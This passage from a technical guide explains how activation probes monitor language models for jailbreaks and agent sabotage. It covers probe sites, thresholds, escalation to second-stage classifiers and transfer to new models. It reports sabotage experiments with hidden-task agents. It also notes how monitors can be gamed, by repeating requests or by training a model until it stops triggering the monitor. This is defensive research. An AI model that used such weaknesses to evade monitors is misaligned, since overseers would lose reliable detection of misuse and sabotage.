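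Even with one layer, a single million-token prompt in the example above would take 8 gigabytes. Kramár and colleagues found that training on long prompts took 22 times the resources of training on short ones, so they looked for pooling rules that work on long prompts after training only on short ones.

### One site or several

Because the arithmetic takes so little compute, the main drawbacks of extra sites are more storage during development, more parameters to fit and more code to maintain. Most of the published evidence on the benefits of extra sites is about layers.

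| Source | What the probe reads | Main result | Alternatives compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues | Residual stream, one middle layer | 0.7% of ordinary short prompts flagged, 8.6% of short attacks missed | Pooling rules, probe types |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | All layers, component not stated | About 1.4% of attacks succeeded, at a 0.1% flag rate on ordinary chats | Fewer layers, training losses, text classifiers |
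| *Telling FIBS* | Residual stream at six depths | AUROC up to 0.987 for sabotage | Probe types, text monitors |

The clearest result comes from Anthropic, which tested probes on about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to attack the system. A probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 consistently let through fewer attacks than probes on fewer layers, and it almost matched a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did, which a biology teacher might notice more than the average user would.

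The sabotage experiment is harder to interpret. *Telling FIBS* trained four kinds of probe on 153,000 conversations with and without deliberate falsehoods, then tested them on agents instructed to carry out a hidden task. Two kinds scored each of the six depths separately and averaged the results. The other two, the joint probes, read all six together. On most of the larger models, the four kinds scored within 0.05 AUROC of one another. On Kimi K3, both joint probes scored 0.98, while the averaged linear probes scored 0.89 and the averaged small neural networks scored 0.94.

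Combining layers may not have caused that gain. The joint probes also have more than a hundred times as many parameters as the linear probes, and they read every token of the last question and answer, while the averaged probes read only one. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the averaged linear probes caught the most sabotage at a 1% false-alarm rate. Even the simplest design used all six depths, so the comparison doesn't show how well a single depth would have done.

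The best probe slightly outperformed the strongest text monitor that saw only the agent's actions, with an AUROC of 0.987 against 0.977 on the same sabotage scenarios. The gap was wider at a strict threshold. When both could flag only 1% of harmless steps in Qwen3.5-397B's runs, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps from the start of the sabotage onwards than Kimi K3 did as a text monitor.

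A team can reasonably start with one block output near the middle of the model and add layers or sublayer outputs one group at a time. Each addition should stay only if, at the threshold the monitor will use, it increases the number of true cases caught on unseen data by more than the sampling error. If the system also steers the model, the candidate sites should come before the point where steering is applied, for the reasons in the previous section. A team that prefers dictionary features to raw activations also has to check that the dictionary at each site preserves the signal.

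### The threshold

A monitor with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms, because real misuse is rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 90% of bad requests and flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are bad and the monitor catches 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. The share of alarms that are true is

90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

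For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 33,000 harmless examples with no false alarms, so a typical benchmark, with a few hundred harmless prompts, is too small to show it.

False alarms also add up over long tasks. If a monitor flags 1% of harmless steps and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 harmless steps is 1 - 0.99³⁰, or 26%. Errors tend to cluster, which lowers the figure. *Telling FIBS* sets its 1% thresholds on the same steps it tests on, so the false alarm rate on new tasks could be higher or lower.

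The safest way to set a threshold is to decide what share of harmless traffic is acceptable to flag, find the score that gives this share on a large sample of real traffic, and then measure how many attacks the monitor still catches. Kramár and colleagues instead assign a weight to each kind of error and choose the threshold with the lowest weighted total. They give a false alarm on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question 2.

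The outcome depends a good deal on these weights. With a weight of 1 for missed attacks, the selected probe flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%. But it missed 17% of short attacks instead of 9%, and 39% of attacks spread over several turns instead of 26%.

A threshold set on one dataset can fail badly on another. In *Linear Probes Transfer*, a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, because the probes gave the toxic prompts lower scores. Benchmarks are therefore a poor basis for setting a live system's threshold.

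### What to do when the alarm sounds

If fewer than one alarm in a hundred is true, automatic refusal would mostly affect innocent users. A better first response is to send the flagged exchange to a slower, more accurate classifier. In the example above, suppose this second classifier confirms 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. That leaves 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so 45% of the remaining alarms are true. The second classifier reads only 1% of the traffic.

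This calculation assumes that the two classifiers make independent mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* found that a probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. A probe therefore works well alongside a text classifier, even where it is slightly less accurate than a second text classifier.

In Anthropic's production system, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange when a probe's score passes a threshold. The final score is then 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in December 2025 without letting it affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system as a whole would have refused 0.05%. The system used about 3.5% as much computation as Anthropic's earlier classifiers. In 198,000 attempts over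 an estimated 1,736 hours, paid attackers found one serious weakness, and none of them got detailed answers to all eight test questions with a single method.

Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. The system lets through prompts that score below the lower threshold, raises an alarm for those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash for a second check. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. They advise against choosing prompts for the second check at random, since an attacker could repeat a request until it wasn't selected.

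The system can also respond by changing the prompt. Weng and colleagues tested this with a classifier that predicts whether a request is harmful and whether the model is about to refuse it. The classifier uses their harmfulness probes on attention outputs and their refusal writing scores for MLPs, both available before the first token of the answer. Based on these predictions, the system adds a reminder to be safe, a reminder to be helpful, both, or neither. The table gives averages over eight models, in percent.

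| Reminder chosen by | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Ordinary requests refused | Alarming but harmless requests refused | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 96.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 | 61.6 |
| Safety reminder every time | 30.5 | 2.9 | 85.2 | 39.5 |
| Attention signal | 39.9 | 0.0 | 74.3 | 38.1 |
| MLP signal | 37.2 | 0.3 | 67.5 | 35.0 |
| Both signals | 35.2 | 0.1 | 55.7 | 30.3 |

Using both signals gave the lowest average error rate, 30.3%, and most of the improvement over the MLP signal alone came from fewer unnecessary refusals. We shouldn't expect the same rate in deployment, because the test used jailbreaks that had already worked and alarming requests that the model had already refused. The two signals measure different things, harmfulness and refusal, so the result supports giving a router both kinds of information. It doesn't show that reading the same measure at two sites improves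 it.

However the developer responds to an alarm, they should be careful about using alarms in training. Training a model against a monitor's score can make the monitor less reliable at any site, because the model may learn to produce the same behaviour without triggering the monitor.

### Moving a monitor to a new model

Developers replace their models every few months, and retraining every probe each time takes labelled data and work. *Linear Probes Transfer* (October 2026) tested whether old probes still work on newer models. It applied probes from four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, unchanged, to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by distillation (training on text written by a stronger model).

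The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors, but the probes' AUROC changed by only -0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by -0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench. A large rotation can lower AUROC only slightly, as the Llama reasoning model illustrates. A probe trained on that model had an AUROC of 0.930. If a 35° rotation were the only difference and the scores were normally distributed, the old probe would keep cos 35°, or 82%, of the separation between the classes, and its AUROC would be about 0.89. It scored 0.897. Some of the rotation was probably in directions that the probe ignores.

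The angle also poorly predicted which probes would do worse, so measuring it can't replace testing the probe. Directions for unrelated properties, such as which group of topics a prompt belonged to, rotated about as much.

The false alarm rate changed more than the AUROC did. At its default threshold, the probe flagged 29% to 42% of alarming but harmless prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. A team that checked only AUROC would have missed this change. The test is a limited guide to deployment because the chat models received plain text without their usual chat format. Other kinds of training may also shift directions differently. In an exploratory study of Olmo 3 7B, Maruyama and Pace found that harmfulness directions were similar within each stage of training but less so between stages.

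These results suggest a routine for every new model, and for any change to the chat template, the numerical precision or the serving software:

1. Check that the hook still reads the intended vector, by comparing research and serving code on a fixed set of prompts.
2. Apply the old probe unchanged to labelled examples run through the new model. With 500 attacks and a detection rate of 90%, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points.
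3. Train a new probe at the same site on the same examples. If it clearly beats the old one on data that neither has seen, replace the old one.
4. Set the threshold again on recent harmless traffic. At a target rate of 0.1%, a sample of 100,000 requests gives about 100 flags, enough to fix the rate to within about 20%.
5. At the new threshold, measure missed attacks separately for short prompts, long prompts, conversations and known jailbreaks. Measure false alarms separately on alarming but harmless requests.
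6. Run the monitor on live traffic without acting on its alarms, and have people review a sample of both flagged and unflagged exchanges before switching it on.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 use few enough resources to run automatically. Only step 3 needs a new probe, and it can reuse the old labels if they describe the text itself. Labels that describe what the old model did, such as whether it gave in to a user or followed an injected instruction, must be replaced with labels based on the new model's behaviour.
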